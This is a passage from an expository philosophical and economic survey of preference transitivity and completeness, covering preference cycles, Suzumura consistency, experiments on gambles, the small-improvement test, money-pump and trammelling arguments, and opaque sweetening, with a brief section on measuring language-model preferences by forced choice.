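Luce, who introduced semiorders, also gave the standard objection to the transitivity of equivalence. The encyclopedia illustrates it with a thousand cups of coffee, numbered from 0 to 999 by how many grains of sugar they contain. A drinker who cannot taste the difference one grain makes finds each cup as good as the next. If equivalence were transitive, she would find cup 0 and cup 999 equally good, but she strictly prefers cup 0.

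One reply is that she can tell neighbouring cups apart indirectly. Suppose she can taste a difference of 100 grains or more, but nothing smaller. Cup 100 tastes different from cup 0 and the same as cup 1, so comparing each with cup 100 separates cup 0 from cup 1. Gustafsson makes this point about cups with one, two and three lumps, in defence of his rule for distinguishing outcomes, and it also applies to Luce's example. But a drinker with only two cups can't make this comparison. She could still keep a preorder by treating neighbouring cups as incomparable, as in the earlier semiorder example.

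Small differences can also produce cycles of strict preference, to which the money-pump argument does apply. Gustafsson's coffee drinker wants less sugar whenever she can't taste the difference, so she prefers one lump to two and two to three, but she prefers three to one because she has a sweet tooth. In Warren Quinn's example, retold in the encyclopedia, a person has a pain device with settings from 0 to 1000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, and he can never go back. Each increase in pain is negligible, so he always prefers to advance, yet at the top he would give up all $10 million to return to 0.

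The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels built similar series out of differences that anyone could notice. One such series starts with a year of agony. A slightly milder pain that lasts far longer seems worse, and a still milder pain that lasts longer again seems worse than that. After enough steps, the pain is a faint irritation that lasts for an immense time, and many people judge this better than the year of agony. Temkin argues that different considerations matter in different comparisons. Duration decides the comparisons between neighbours, but the kind of pain decides the comparison between the ends of the series. If he is right, "better than" isn't transitive, and an agent that prefers what is better will have cyclic preferences.

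A defender of transitivity has to reject a step or accept that the irritation is worse. Rejecting a step is less arbitrary than it sounds. Suppose that pain of intensity s lasting d years has badness s × d/(1 + d). Extra time then always makes a pain worse, but its badness never reaches s. Ranking pains by badness is transitive because it compares numbers. A year at intensity 100 has badness 50. At intensity 99, a pain has to last a little over a year to be worse than that. At intensity 51 it has to last more than fifty years, and at intensity 50 no length of time is enough. If each step adds very little badness, this ranking agrees with the first 49 steps of the series and still counts the year of agony as worse than any amount of irritation.

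Keeping transitivity in this way requires a sharp break between intensities 51 and 50, which hardly differ. Someone persuaded by the spectrum argument will find that break harder to believe than a cycle. But the break comes where durations are very long, and people's sense of how bad a near-endless pain would be is poor evidence. A person who accepts the cycle must explain how to choose from the whole series, since every pain in it is worse than some other.

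### Suzumura consistency

If preferences aren't total, transitivity can fail without a cycle, because an agent with A ≽ B and B ≽ C may have no view on how A and C compare. *Suzumura consistency*, named after the economist Kotaro Suzumura, allows this and forbids only cycles of weak preference that contain a strict preference. Formally, if A₁ ≽ A₂ ≽ … ≽ Aₙ, then Aₙ ≻ A₁ does not hold.

Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more than Suzumura consistency when preferences are incomplete. His example is a teacher who knows her students' marks only as ranges.

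| Student | Maths | English |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80–90 | 60–70 |
| Bob | 56–65 | 66–75 |
| Carol | 75–85 | 55–65 |

The teacher treats two students as level in a subject if their ranges overlap. Ann ranks above Bob, since she is better at maths and level with him in English. Bob and Carol rank equally, since each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. Transitivity would require the teacher to rank Ann above Carol. Bradley says the teacher may draw this conclusion but needn't.

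He gives three further arguments for the condition. It excludes the cycles that money pumps exploit. A relation can be extended to a total preorder that keeps every strict preference, as when the teacher adds "Ann above Carol", if and only if it meets the condition. Together with totality, the condition implies transitivity. If A ≽ B ≽ C, the condition excludes C ≻ A, so A ≽ C by totality.

The example depends on calling Bob and Carol equal, which is open to doubt. If they were truly tied, an improvement in either should break the tie. But if Bob's maths range rose by a point, Carol would still be better at maths and Bob at English, so the teacher would still rank them equally. If Bob and Carol are instead incomparable, the teacher's ranking is an ordinary preorder and already satisfies transitivity.

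Weakening transitivity also makes choosing more complicated. If the teacher must award one prize, the rule of choosing any maximal option permits Ann or Carol but excludes Bob, even though he ranks equally with Carol. Bradley proposes a stricter rule, *strong maximality*, which removes every option to which the agent strictly prefers another, then repeatedly removes any option equivalent to one already removed. This eliminates Bob, then Carol, and leaves Ann, who would also win under the transitive ranking that the teacher declined to adopt. For finite sets of options, Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if preferences are Suzumura consistent.

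### Testing people with gambles

Cyclic preferences in people would undermine any theory that describes people as maximising utility, but they wouldn't show that cycles are rational. Such preferences are hard to detect because people often choose differently when they face the same pair of options twice.

*Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) reported that preference cycles could be produced predictably. Tversky used five gambles, each with a chance of winning a sum of money and otherwise nothing. In 2007 dollars, they ranged from a 7/24 chance of $28.00 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40, in steps of 1/24 and $1.40. He expected some people to ignore a difference of 1/24 and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when the difference in chances was large. Such a person prefers the gamble with the larger prize in each neighboring pair, but prefers the 11/24 chance of $22.40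 to the 7/24 chance of $28.00, which completes a cycle.

*Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of Tversky's experiment. He screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who showed this tendency. Over five weekly sessions, each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles and played one of their chosen gambles for real in each session. Tversky counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if they chose it more than half the time. By this standard, five of the eight had statistically significant cycles.

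Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that majorities can cycle even when every individual preference is transitive. They imagine an academic adviser who always picks the nearest of three meeting places. She ranks them alumni center, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni center on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni center, library on Fridays. She therefore chooses the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, each two thirds of the time. The lotteries E, F and G cycle in much the same way, since any three prizes drawn from them have a transitive order.

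Their own test allows a person's ranking to vary from one choice to the next, provided that it is transitive each time. Whenever someone ranks A over B and B over C, they then also rank A over C, so the choice probabilities must satisfy

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

The adviser satisfies the inequality, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who makes these three choices 90%, 90% and 70% of the time violates it, since 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1, even though their majority choices contain no cycle. For forced choices among up to five gambles, some mixture of strict rankings can produce the data if and only if every triple satisfies the inequality.

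When Regenwetter and colleagues applied the test to Tversky's eight participants, six broke at least one inequality, but only one did so by a statistically significant margin. They then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and three sets of five gambles, with 20 choices for every pair. Of the 54 data sets, two showed significant violations, both from the same student. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce two or three. The test had a fair chance of catching real violations, since in simulations it rejected about 77% of randomly chosen alternatives to the model.

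Ranyard and colleagues reach a conclusion less favorable to transitivity from Tversky's data and four replications, including the one by Regenwetter and colleagues. The five studies had 116 participants, 26 of whom had no data for the main task. A Bayesian analysis strongly supported models with majority cycles for 35% of the 116, and models that break the inequality above for 23% (27 people). The 23% is stronger evidence against transitivity, because varying but transitive rankings can't explain it. Only one of the 27 came from the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues. Separate choices partly predicted who would have majority cycles. The analysis strongly supported a model with such cycles for 20 of the 29 people whom those choices had marked as likely to have them, and for five of the 31 whom they had not.

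Tversky designed his gambles to detect people who ignore small differences in probability, so we can infer little about ordinary choices from how often those gambles produce cycles. Butler and Pogrebna instead modelled their lotteries on E, F and G, and found that cycles could be the most common pattern of preference.

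## Total preorders, and the difference between equivalence and incomparability

A relation ≽ on lotteries is *total* if, for any two lotteries A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A (or both). Neither totality nor transitivity implies the other. The rule that ranked E above F, F above G and G above E is total but not transitive, and stochastic dominance is transitive but leaves some pairs of lotteries unranked.

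Totality implies reflexivity, because the condition also covers A paired with itself. So any relation that is total and transitive is a total preorder. A preorder allows four cases for a pair, and totality rules out only the one in which neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds, so exactly one of A ≻ B, B ≻ A and A ∼ B holds.

In a total preorder, the classes of equivalent lotteries form a single ranking, so for any two different classes, one ranks above the other. Of the 13 total preorders on three lotteries, six have no ties, six place two tied lotteries above or below the third, and one ties all three.

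In a total preorder, strict preference is negatively transitive, which means that if A+ ≻ B and B ≻ A both fail, then A+ ≻ A fails too. So if an agent strictly prefers neither A nor B to the other, but strictly prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A itself, it must also strictly prefer A+ to B, however slight the improvement.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of the theory, wrote that it was "very dubious" whether treating totality as valid was appropriate or even convenient (1953 edition, p. 630). Robert Aumann's 1962 article was the first systematic treatment of expected utility without totality. McCarthy and colleagues cite his remark (p. 446) that all the axioms are implausible as descriptions of people, but that only totality is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

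### The small-improvement test

An agent that has no strict preference between two lotteries may find them equivalent or incomparable. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, describe a patient who must choose between treatment A, which should give her 20 more years at 70 percent quality of life, and treatment B, which should give her 15 more years at 90 percent. She may find it hard to say which she prefers.

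To find out whether she considers the treatments equivalent, we can offer her A+, which is the same as A but gives her one more month. She prefers A+ to A. If A and B were equivalent, she would also prefer A+ to B, because A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B imply A+ ≻ B in any preorder. If she still has no preference between A+ and B, then A and B are incomparable.

A patient who multiplies years by quality has no such gap. She gets 14 for A and 13.5 for B, so she prefers A. If B offered 93⅓ percent quality instead of 90, the two treatments would tie at 14, and adding one month to A would make her prefer A.

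The test goes back to the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (1974). Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl illustrate it in *Consequences of comparability* (2021) with two careers in very different fields. Someone may have no preference between the two careers and still have none after the salary in one goes up slightly, even though she prefers that career with the higher salary to the same career with the lower one.

The test can show that two lotteries are incomparable, but it can't rule incomparability out, because a large enough improvement to one of two incomparable lotteries can make it better than the other. For example, stochastic dominance leaves the lotteries A = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) and B = (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) incomparable. Moving 0.01 of probability from *worst* to *middle* improves A to (0.19, 0.31, 0.5), which still doesn't dominate B, so the test detects the incomparability. Moving 0.1 instead improves A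 to C = (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), which does dominate B. Someone who tried only that improvement might wrongly conclude that A and B were equivalent.

Karni and Vierø use sure sums of money to measure the width of a gap in an agent's preferences. Suppose a gamble pays $100 or nothing with equal chances. An agent prefers the gamble to any sum below $35 and prefers any sum above $45 to the gamble, but does not rank the sums from $35 to $45 against it. The gap is $10 wide. If an agent's preferences over such gambles are total, the two thresholds coincide and the width is zero.

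### Gap, ignorance, vagueness or parity

Not everyone accepts that the patient's preferences have a gap. The usual argument for a gap is that the options differ along several dimensions and nothing fixes how to weigh them. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject this argument in *The case for comparability*, where they quote several versions of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that when two ordeals differ greatly in both length and intensity, there is no scale on which to weigh one against the other. Hans Kamp gave the example of Smith, who is less quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Quick wits and problem-solving are both signs of cleverness, and we have no rule for trading them off, so neither man is cleverer until somebody decides how to use the word.

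A second explanation is that the patient does have a ranking but doesn't know it. Dorr and colleagues think that people who find the small-improvement case convincing are confusing the lack of a known preference with the lack of any preference. Suppose that, given the right considerations, she would trade years for quality at some definite rate. By that rate, either A+ is better than B or B is better than A, but she can't tell which, and a month more or less doesn't help her find out. Her hesitation would look the same if her ranking had a gap. This explanation is plausible for a person's judgements but less so for a designer's specification, because if a designer writes down a relation that contains neither (A, B) nor (B, A), there need be no hidden ranking behind it.

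A third explanation is *vagueness*. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test fails to distinguish incomparability from indeterminacy in the words "better than", "worse than" and "equally as good as". One extra hair doesn't turn a borderline bald man into one who is clearly not bald. In the same way, with one extra month, A may still be a borderline case of being better than B. Dorr and colleagues accept the law of excluded middle even for vague statements, so on their view A is either better than B or not, though it may be indefinite which. They suspect that many people say "A is not at least as good as B" when they are entitled only to "A is not definitely at least as good as B".

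Someone who takes this view can still use a preorder with gaps. Suppose each acceptable way of making "better" precise gives a total preorder. To record only the definite comparisons, let A ≽ B mean that A is at least as good as B on all of them. This relation is reflexive and transitive because each precise ranking is, but it leaves A and B unranked whenever two precise rankings strictly disagree about them. *Incomparability and the Huge Improvement Arguments* tries to overcome the difficulty by considering huge improvements instead of small ones, and argues that some options with a good feature and a bad feature are not positive, negative or even fairly neutral overall.

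The philosopher Ruth Chang proposes a fourth explanation, that A and B are *on a par*. Parity is meant to be a positive relation between two comparable items when neither is better and they are not equally good. Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. We can imagine improving the sculptor in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no such step could make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. But the small-improvement test suggests that neither is more creative and that they aren't equally creative, so she concludes that there is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good.

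Her argument depends on a long series of small steps, which can mislead, as in the example of the thousand cups of coffee. If "comparable" is vague, each step can look harmless even though the series as a whole crosses the boundary between comparable and incomparable. Whether she is right also makes no difference to a preference relation, because parity and incomparability both fall in the cell where neither A ≽ B nor B ≽ A holds. Dorr and colleagues therefore count Chang as a defender of incomparability in their sense. Recording the difference would require a second primitive relation alongside ≽.

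### The case that everyone has total preferences

Most defenders of totality present it as a requirement of rationality. Dorr and colleagues defend the bolder claim that everybody's preferences are total, rational or not. Their argument starts from the logic of comparative expressions, such as "taller than" and "at least as useful as". They hold that all such expressions obey Comparability, the principle that if x and y can each be assessed for how F they are, then x is at least as F as y or y is at least as F as x.

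One argument for Comparability is that people accept inferences that would be invalid without it. For example, if Sue's invention is useful and Lou's isn't, then surely Sue's is more useful than Lou's. Lou's can't be at least as useful as Sue's, since it would then be useful too. But to conclude that Sue's is more useful, we also need hers to be at least as useful as Lou's, and only Comparability guarantees that. If the two inventions could be incomparable, one might be useful and the other not, without either being more useful.

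"Prefers" isn't a comparative, so they link it to one by proposing that someone prefers x to y if and only if she likes x more than y. It sounds incoherent to say that somebody likes vanilla more than chocolate but doesn't prefer it, and the natural way to say "I prefer tea to coffee" in Finnish or Mandarin is literally "I like tea more". If this link holds, anyone who has some preferences about each treatment must like one more than the other or like them equally, so the patient in the small-improvement case can't exist as described.

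The argument proves more than totality. "Likes more than" is also transitive, so by the same link nobody could have cyclic preferences, however irrational they were. Dorr and colleagues point this out as a reason for doubters to attack the link rather than Comparability. Experiments have found cycles in some people's choices that can't be explained by switching between transitive rankings. A defender of the link can reply that such choices don't reflect what those people prefer, but then it is hard to see what choices could count against totality or transitivity.

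A more serious limit is that the argument concerns only ordinary comparative words. Its proponents accept that a technical relation can break the pattern. Logicians sometimes use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails", and for many pairs of propositions, neither entails the other. A preorder on lotteries can be such a relation. The grammar of "more" gives no reason to think that stochastic dominance must rank A against B. So even if the argument is right about what people like, it doesn't show that a relation with gaps is impossible, or that it is a bad way to describe an agent's dispositions or a designer's aims.

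### Why forced choice hides gaps

If an experimenter makes the patient take A or B, she will take one of them, whether she prefers it, is indifferent or can't compare the two. So a record of one forced choice for every pair is total by construction. Repeating the question doesn't distinguish indifference from incomparability, because if she picks A half the time, she may be indifferent, or she may be unable to compare them and be picking arbitrarily.

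In 2005, the economist Michael Mandler distinguished choices from tastes. As *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes his approach, choices are total by construction but may be intransitive, while tastes are transitive but may be incomplete. The patient can choose A over B on one day, B over A+ on another, and A+ over A on a third. Her choices form a cycle, but her only preference among the three options is A+ ≻ A. Anyone who builds a money pump argument from her choices would wrongly attribute cyclic preferences to her. The next section discusses whether such choices can harm her.

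Comparisons with other options can reveal a gap. In 2006, Kfir Eliaz and Efe Ok proposed a test that, like equipotency, counts two options as equivalent only if they compare the same way with every other option. Karni and Vierø reach an equivalent test through Galaabaatar and Karni's definition of weak preference, in which A ≽ B means that everything strictly better than A is also strictly better than B. Two lotteries are then equivalent exactly when the same lotteries are strictly better than each of them. The treatment A+ is strictly better than A but not than B, so A and B aren't equivalent.

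Suppose the patient is willing to take any available option unless she prefers another one. Offered A and B, she would take either. If A+ is added, she will no longer take A, but she will still take B. A total preorder can't produce this pattern, because if A and B are equivalent, A+ is preferred to both or to neither. To use this pattern as a test for incomparability, a researcher has to know every option the patient would be willing to take, and a single choice reveals only one of them.

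### Letting people decline to rank

Nielsen and Rigotti asked their 639 main participants to compare gambles that depended on a dictionary's word of the day, such as one that paid $14 if the word was not a verb and $2 if it was. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or answer "I don't know how I rank" them. Their answers were used to train an algorithm that later picked a gamble for them from a pair they had never seen. The algorithm didn't use the "don't know" answers, so participants who didn't know how they ranked a pair had a reason to say so.

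About 39% of participants used the "don't know" answer at least once, but it made up only around 3% of all answers, and those who used it did so for an average of 3.3 questions out of 50. Participants distinguished it from indifference. When the two gambles were identical, 93% called them equal and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. Participants also tended to call gambles equal when the payoffs were similar and to say "don't know" when the payoffs were far apart, which fits the idea that large trade-offs cause gaps in preferences.

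In a separate treatment with 200 people, some payoffs were unknown amounts. When asked to compare a gamble paying $14 or x with one paying $14 or y, 36% said they didn't know, and 76% gave that answer at least once during the treatment. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as a sign that people are willing to use the answer when it applies. But these participants would have had a clear preference if they had known x and y, so the answer reflects missing knowledge as well as missing preferences. Dorr and colleagues could accept all of the data, since a person who has a total ranking but doesn't know it ought to say "I don't know how I rank them."

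Forcing the same people to choose one option from each of the same pairs made them less consistent. Transitivity failed in 4.0% of forced choices, compared with 1.7% of strict preferences in the free version, or 3.3% including violations that involved indifference. Of the failures under forced choice, 29% involved a pair that the person had elsewhere called equal or unknown. Such pairs also appeared in 22% of the comparisons that respected transitivity, so these pairs explain only some of the failures.

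When people had stated a strict preference in the free version, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time under forced choice. If each reversal reveals a gap the person is unaware of, 98% of participants had gaps of one kind or the other. That figure is probably weak evidence of gaps, because some reversals may be accidental. People also failed to state a preference for the better gamble in 11% of cases where it paid more whatever happened, which suggests they made a fair number of mistakes. Even if only 5% of answers reversed by accident, about nine people in ten would reverse at least once in 45 questions. Reversals were most common on the questions where other people most often said "don't know" (correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two sets of questions), which is better evidence of gaps. Still, two gambles of nearly equal value could produce both mistakes and hesitation without any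 gap.

Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, used a design that doesn't rely on people reporting their own uncertainty. Participants could win €15 by drawing their colour from one of two urns. One urn held 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. The other had a known composition, which changed over 21 questions from all red to all black in steps of five balls. In each question, participants could pick either urn or let a fair random device pick for them.

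Someone who assigns the unknown urn a single probability of winning can be indifferent at most once, when the known urn offers the same probability. About half of the participants used the random device several times. But they hardly ever used it more than once when choosing between a gamble with known chances and a sure payment, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation.

Someone with total preferences could also use the device repeatedly because they like to spread their bets. The published version, Cettolin and Riedl's *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), added a second experiment to separate this explanation from incomparability. According to Nielsen and Rigotti's summary, incomparability accounts for some of the randomising and a liking for randomisation accounts for the rest.

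The two studies differ on where gaps come from. Cettolin and Riedl found evidence of them when the probabilities were unknown and almost none when they were known. Nielsen and Rigotti found that nearly as many people reported gaps when told the probabilities (37%) as when not told them (39%), and concluded that people are mainly unsure about their attitude to risk. The tasks differ in several ways, so neither result refutes the other. Nielsen and Rigotti's result matters more for a theory of preferences over lotteries, because the probabilities in a lottery are given.

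Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, object that Nielsen and Rigotti's payment scheme doesn't strictly reward honest answers and gives people no way to express a preference for randomising. In their own experiment, participants bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each bet, they stated what chance of winning the same prize they considered as good as the bet, either as a single number or as a range. If the chance they were later offered fell inside their range, a coin toss decided whether they received it or the bet.

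Some ranges are incompatible with a very broad class of total preferences. Suppose a participant gives the range 0.45 to 0.55 for both bets. She has then asked for a coin toss between a 0.54 chance of the prize and the left bet, rather than the 0.54 chance itself, and has done the same for the right bet. Assume that her preferences are a total preorder and *convex*, meaning that a mixture of two options is at least as good as a third whenever both options are. An even mixture of the two coin tosses must then be at least as good as the 0.54 chance. Exactly one of the bets wins, so an even mixture of the bets wins half the time whichever shape is larger. The mixture of coin tosses gives a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.54 = 0.52, so she would have to consider a 0.52 chance at least as good as a 0.54 chance of the same prize.

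Many participants' choices fitted ordinary expected utility with a single subjective probability. Those that didn't were often inconsistent even with the broad class. Since convexity already allows for people who like to hedge, a taste for hedging can't explain these answers. Other evidence suggests such a taste is uncommon. In *Motivating Mixtures*, a study of why people choose mixtures of lotteries, Adeney (2026) found fewer than 15% of observations consistent with convex preferences. The shapes task concerns beliefs, however. Everyone in it prefers a larger chance of the prize, so it can't reveal a gap in what someone wants, like the patient's.

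### Forced choices by language models

Researchers have used forced choice to measure the preferences of language models too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs drawn from a list of 500 described outcomes, and presented each pair in both orders. They then gave each outcome x a value that varies from one choice to the next, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x), so that the probability of choosing x over y is

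Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and for the largest models the estimated probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%. The study also included lotteries. In larger models, the value fitted to a lottery came closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes.

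The low rate of cycles is evidence of transitivity, since forced choices can still form cycles. The study provides much weaker evidence of totality, because the prompt required a choice for every pair and the fitted means rank all the outcomes whatever the answers. If a model always picks the option listed first, its choices split evenly once the two orders are averaged, and the formula assigns the two outcomes equal means. An incomparable pair could produce the same split. Testing small improvements to one outcome would help distinguish equivalence from incomparability, but only partly. If the split stays near even after an improvement, the formula can fit it with large variances, which treats possible incomparability as noise around a total ranking.

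## Choosing well without total preferences

An agent who can't rank two options still has to choose when both are available, and there may be no best one. An option is *best* if it is at least as good as every alternative on the menu. It is *maximal* if the agent strictly prefers no alternative to it. Every best option is maximal, because A ≽ B rules out B ≻ A. In a total preorder, every maximal option is also best.

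The difference between a maximal option and a best one matters to the patient in Karni and Vierø's example. She prefers treatment A+ to treatment A, which gives her a month less, and she doesn't rank treatment B against either. If all three are available, A+ and B are maximal, but none of them is best.

Under a preorder, a finite menu always has a maximal option. The agent can find one by starting with any option and moving to another whenever it strictly prefers that one. Strict preference is transitive and irreflexive, so each new option is strictly better than all the earlier ones and the search never returns to them. The search must therefore end on a finite menu, and it can end only at a maximal option. An infinite menu, such as one offering every possible sum of money, may have none. If a menu has a best option, every maximal option is equivalent to it, since the two are comparable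 and neither is strictly better. Gaps in the agent's preferences therefore affect the choice only when the menu has no best option.

The obvious rule is to choose any maximal option. Critics of preferential gaps mostly accept this rule for a single choice but object that it fails over a series of choices.

### The trading argument

Suppose the patient has a booking for A+, and a clerk offers to swap it for B. She prefers neither, so she may accept. The clerk then offers to swap B for A, and she may accept for the same reason. If she makes both swaps, she ends up with A, which is a month worse than A+, although she never swapped a treatment for one she liked less. If the clerk makes both treatments slightly worse as the swaps continue, she can keep losing months this way.

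The argument has four premises:

- The gap survives a small improvement, so B is incomparable with both A+ and A.
- When she prefers neither of two options, she may take either.
- What she may take depends only on the options in front of her, not on what she gave up earlier or on later offers.
- Rational preferences never permit a series of choices that ends in something strictly worse than what the agent could have kept.

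The last premise is a stronger assumption than the money pump against cycles needs. An agent with cyclic preferences wants to make each trade, whereas the patient is free to refuse. If she decides on each offer by tossing a fair coin, she keeps A+ half the time and ends up with B or A a quarter of the time each. If she trades only when she prefers the alternative, she never loses anything. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, accept the pump against cycles but concede that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best pumps against cycles.

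A defender of totality can reply that she shouldn't have to rely on luck or inertia to avoid the loss, and that sound preferences would rule it out. That demand is reasonable, but her preferences needn't meet it alone. If she gives up the third premise, a better rule for choosing could rule out the loss.

### Rules that look beyond the current offer

One such rule is never to take an option if you strictly prefer something you have already turned down. Once the patient has given up A+, she can't take A, so she keeps B.

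An agent whose preferences form a preorder can always avoid ending up with something strictly worse than an option she has turned down. Suppose she has avoided this so far and is now offered X. If she strictly prefers X to what she holds, she can take it. By transitivity, anything strictly better than X is also strictly better than what she holds, and she has turned down no such option. If she doesn't strictly prefer X, she can keep what she holds.

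This makes her choice depend on her past. Two patients with the same preferences, both booked in for B and both offered A, may have to answer differently because one of them used to hold A+. Gustafsson argued against resolute agents with cyclic preferences on the principle that only what an agent can still reach should count. That principle also rules out this dependence on the past, and anyone who relies on it against cycles can't drop it here. But a resolute agent with cyclic preferences has to refuse something it prefers to what it holds. The patient refuses only A, which she doesn't prefer to B, so her history settles a choice that her preferences had left open.

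A second approach is forward-looking. In a preorder, Bradley's strong maximality permits exactly the maximal options, because any option equivalent to a non-maximal one is also non-maximal. The decision theorist Sami Petersen applies the rule to plans instead of single options, and calls the result *Dynamic Strong Maximality*. At the start, the agent lists its available plans and discards those whose outcomes aren't strongly maximal. After that, it follows only the remaining plans. The patient has three plans: refuse the first swap and get A+, accept it and refuse the second to get B, or accept both and get A. She discards the third because she prefers A+ to A. If she swaps A+ for B, the only remaining plan she can still follow is to keep B.

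Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never ends up with something it considers worse than what another course of action would predictably have brought. When the agent knows every offer in advance, this holds because the agent carries out a surviving plan, and it prefers no other attainable outcome to the one that plan leads to. If there are finitely many plans, at least one survives, because a finite menu always has a maximal option.

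The proof therefore assumes an agent that foresees the possible offers and sticks to its plan. If the agent has only probabilities for later offers, its plans lead to lotteries, and it needs preferences over those. Its plan may not cover an offer it had never thought of. The rule about options already turned down still works then, since the agent only has to remember those options.

### Acting as if preferences were total

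Once the patient has settled on B, she refuses to swap it for A. She then behaves just like a patient who ranks B above A+ and A+ above A. Critics conclude that, in practice, she closed the gap in her preferences as soon as she picked a plan. The rule about options already turned down has a similar effect more slowly, because every refusal narrows what she may take later. This narrowing is called *trammelling*.

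Petersen answers that the patient's options narrowed only through her first choice of plan, which was arbitrary. Both A+ and B were permissible at the start. Given the same menu again, she might take A+, which a patient who preferred B to A+ would never do. The small-improvement test rules out her finding A+ and B equivalent, so any total preorder would mispredict her choices.

The critics can grant all of this and reply that if we deal with her only once, only her behaviour on that occasion matters, and that behaviour fits a total ranking. Both sides seem right. The gap shows up when we compare occasions, but not within a single planned run. This matters a great deal to anyone who wanted the gap to shape the agent's conduct throughout the run. But it is a poor argument that gaps are irrational, since acting like a patient with rational total preferences is hardly a fault.

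### Opaque sweetening

So far the patient has known the outcome of each choice. In 2010 the philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle, now called *opaque sweetening*, about incomplete preferences when outcomes are uncertain. Let B+ be treatment B with an extra month. The patient prefers A+ to A and B+ to B, but doesn't rank either version of A against either version of B. A fair coin toss will determine her treatment, and she must choose between two gambles.

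| Gamble | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A | B |
| Sweetened | B+ | A+ |

Stochastic dominance favours the sweetened gamble. Both gambles offer a half chance of something at least as good as A and a half chance of something at least as good as B, but only the sweetened one offers any chance of something as good as A+ or B+. Yet if the coin lands heads, she won't prefer the sweetened gamble's B+ to the other's A, and if it lands tails, she won't prefer its A+ to the other's B. Francis and Gustafsson call the opposing principle *Statewise Maximality*: if she may lack a preference for one gamble's outcome in every state, she may also lack a preference for that gamble.

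Preferences over lotteries can't respect this principle here. If we swap heads and tails in the sweetened gamble, it gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails, which is better than the plain gamble in both states. The swap changes no probabilities, so the two versions are the same lottery. A defender of Statewise Maximality therefore needs preferences over gambles that specify which outcome occurs in each state, as Hare's framework does. Hare cautiously sided with *Prospectism*, the view that she should choose by the probabilities of the outcomes alone. Doody's *Parity, Prospects, and Predominance* (2019) defends that view against the complaint that it can require an option that cannot turn out better, but raises other problems for it.

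There are two main arguments for Statewise Maximality. One appeals to deference. The patient knows that if she learned how the coin landed, she wouldn't prefer the sweetened gamble, so she may as well not prefer it now. The other, which Francis and Gustafsson find in work by Miriam Schoenfield, is that the point of choosing between gambles is to get outcomes one prefers, and the sweetened gamble is certain not to give the patient an outcome she prefers to the one the plain gamble would have given her.

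Francis and Gustafsson reply to the first argument with a choice between two lotteries. One gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The patient knows that she will prefer one to the other after the toss, but she should still be indifferent now. So people can't always adopt the attitude they know they would have with full information, and a defender of the argument has to explain why the lack of a preference is a special case. Limiting deference to attitudes that decide which option to choose doesn't help. Someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that one of the bets will turn out better than not betting, but betting can still be irrational.

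One objection to the second argument is that the natural way to develop it counts a state as neutral when the agent prefers neither outcome, so a gamble that is better in one state and neutral in the others would be better overall. The next table shows what happens with three equally likely states.

| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A+ | B | A |
| Second | A | A+ | B |
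| Third | B | A | A+ |

The first gamble gives a better outcome than the second in state 1, and neither gives a better outcome in the other states. The second is better than the third in the same way, and the third is better than the first. These comparisons form a cycle, even though all three gambles give A+, B and A with probability one third each.

Francis and Gustafsson prefer to look at the considerations behind each outcome. Treatment A gives the patient 20 years at 70 percent quality, and B gives her 15 years at 90 percent. The sweetened gamble is 20 points better on quality if the coin lands heads, and the plain gamble is better by the same amount if it lands tails, so quality cancels out. The plain gamble gives her more time on heads, by five years minus a month, and the sweetened gamble gives her more time on tails, by five years plus a month. Everything she cares about is balanced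 except for some extra time, which favours the sweetened gamble.

They also give a direct argument. Let P be a poor treatment, worse than A and B in every respect the patient cares about. They assume that when one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect, she doesn't mind which outcome occurs in which of two equally likely states. The argument uses four gambles over three equally likely states.

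| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | P |
| 2 | P | B | A |
| 3 | B | P | A |
| 4 | B | A | P |

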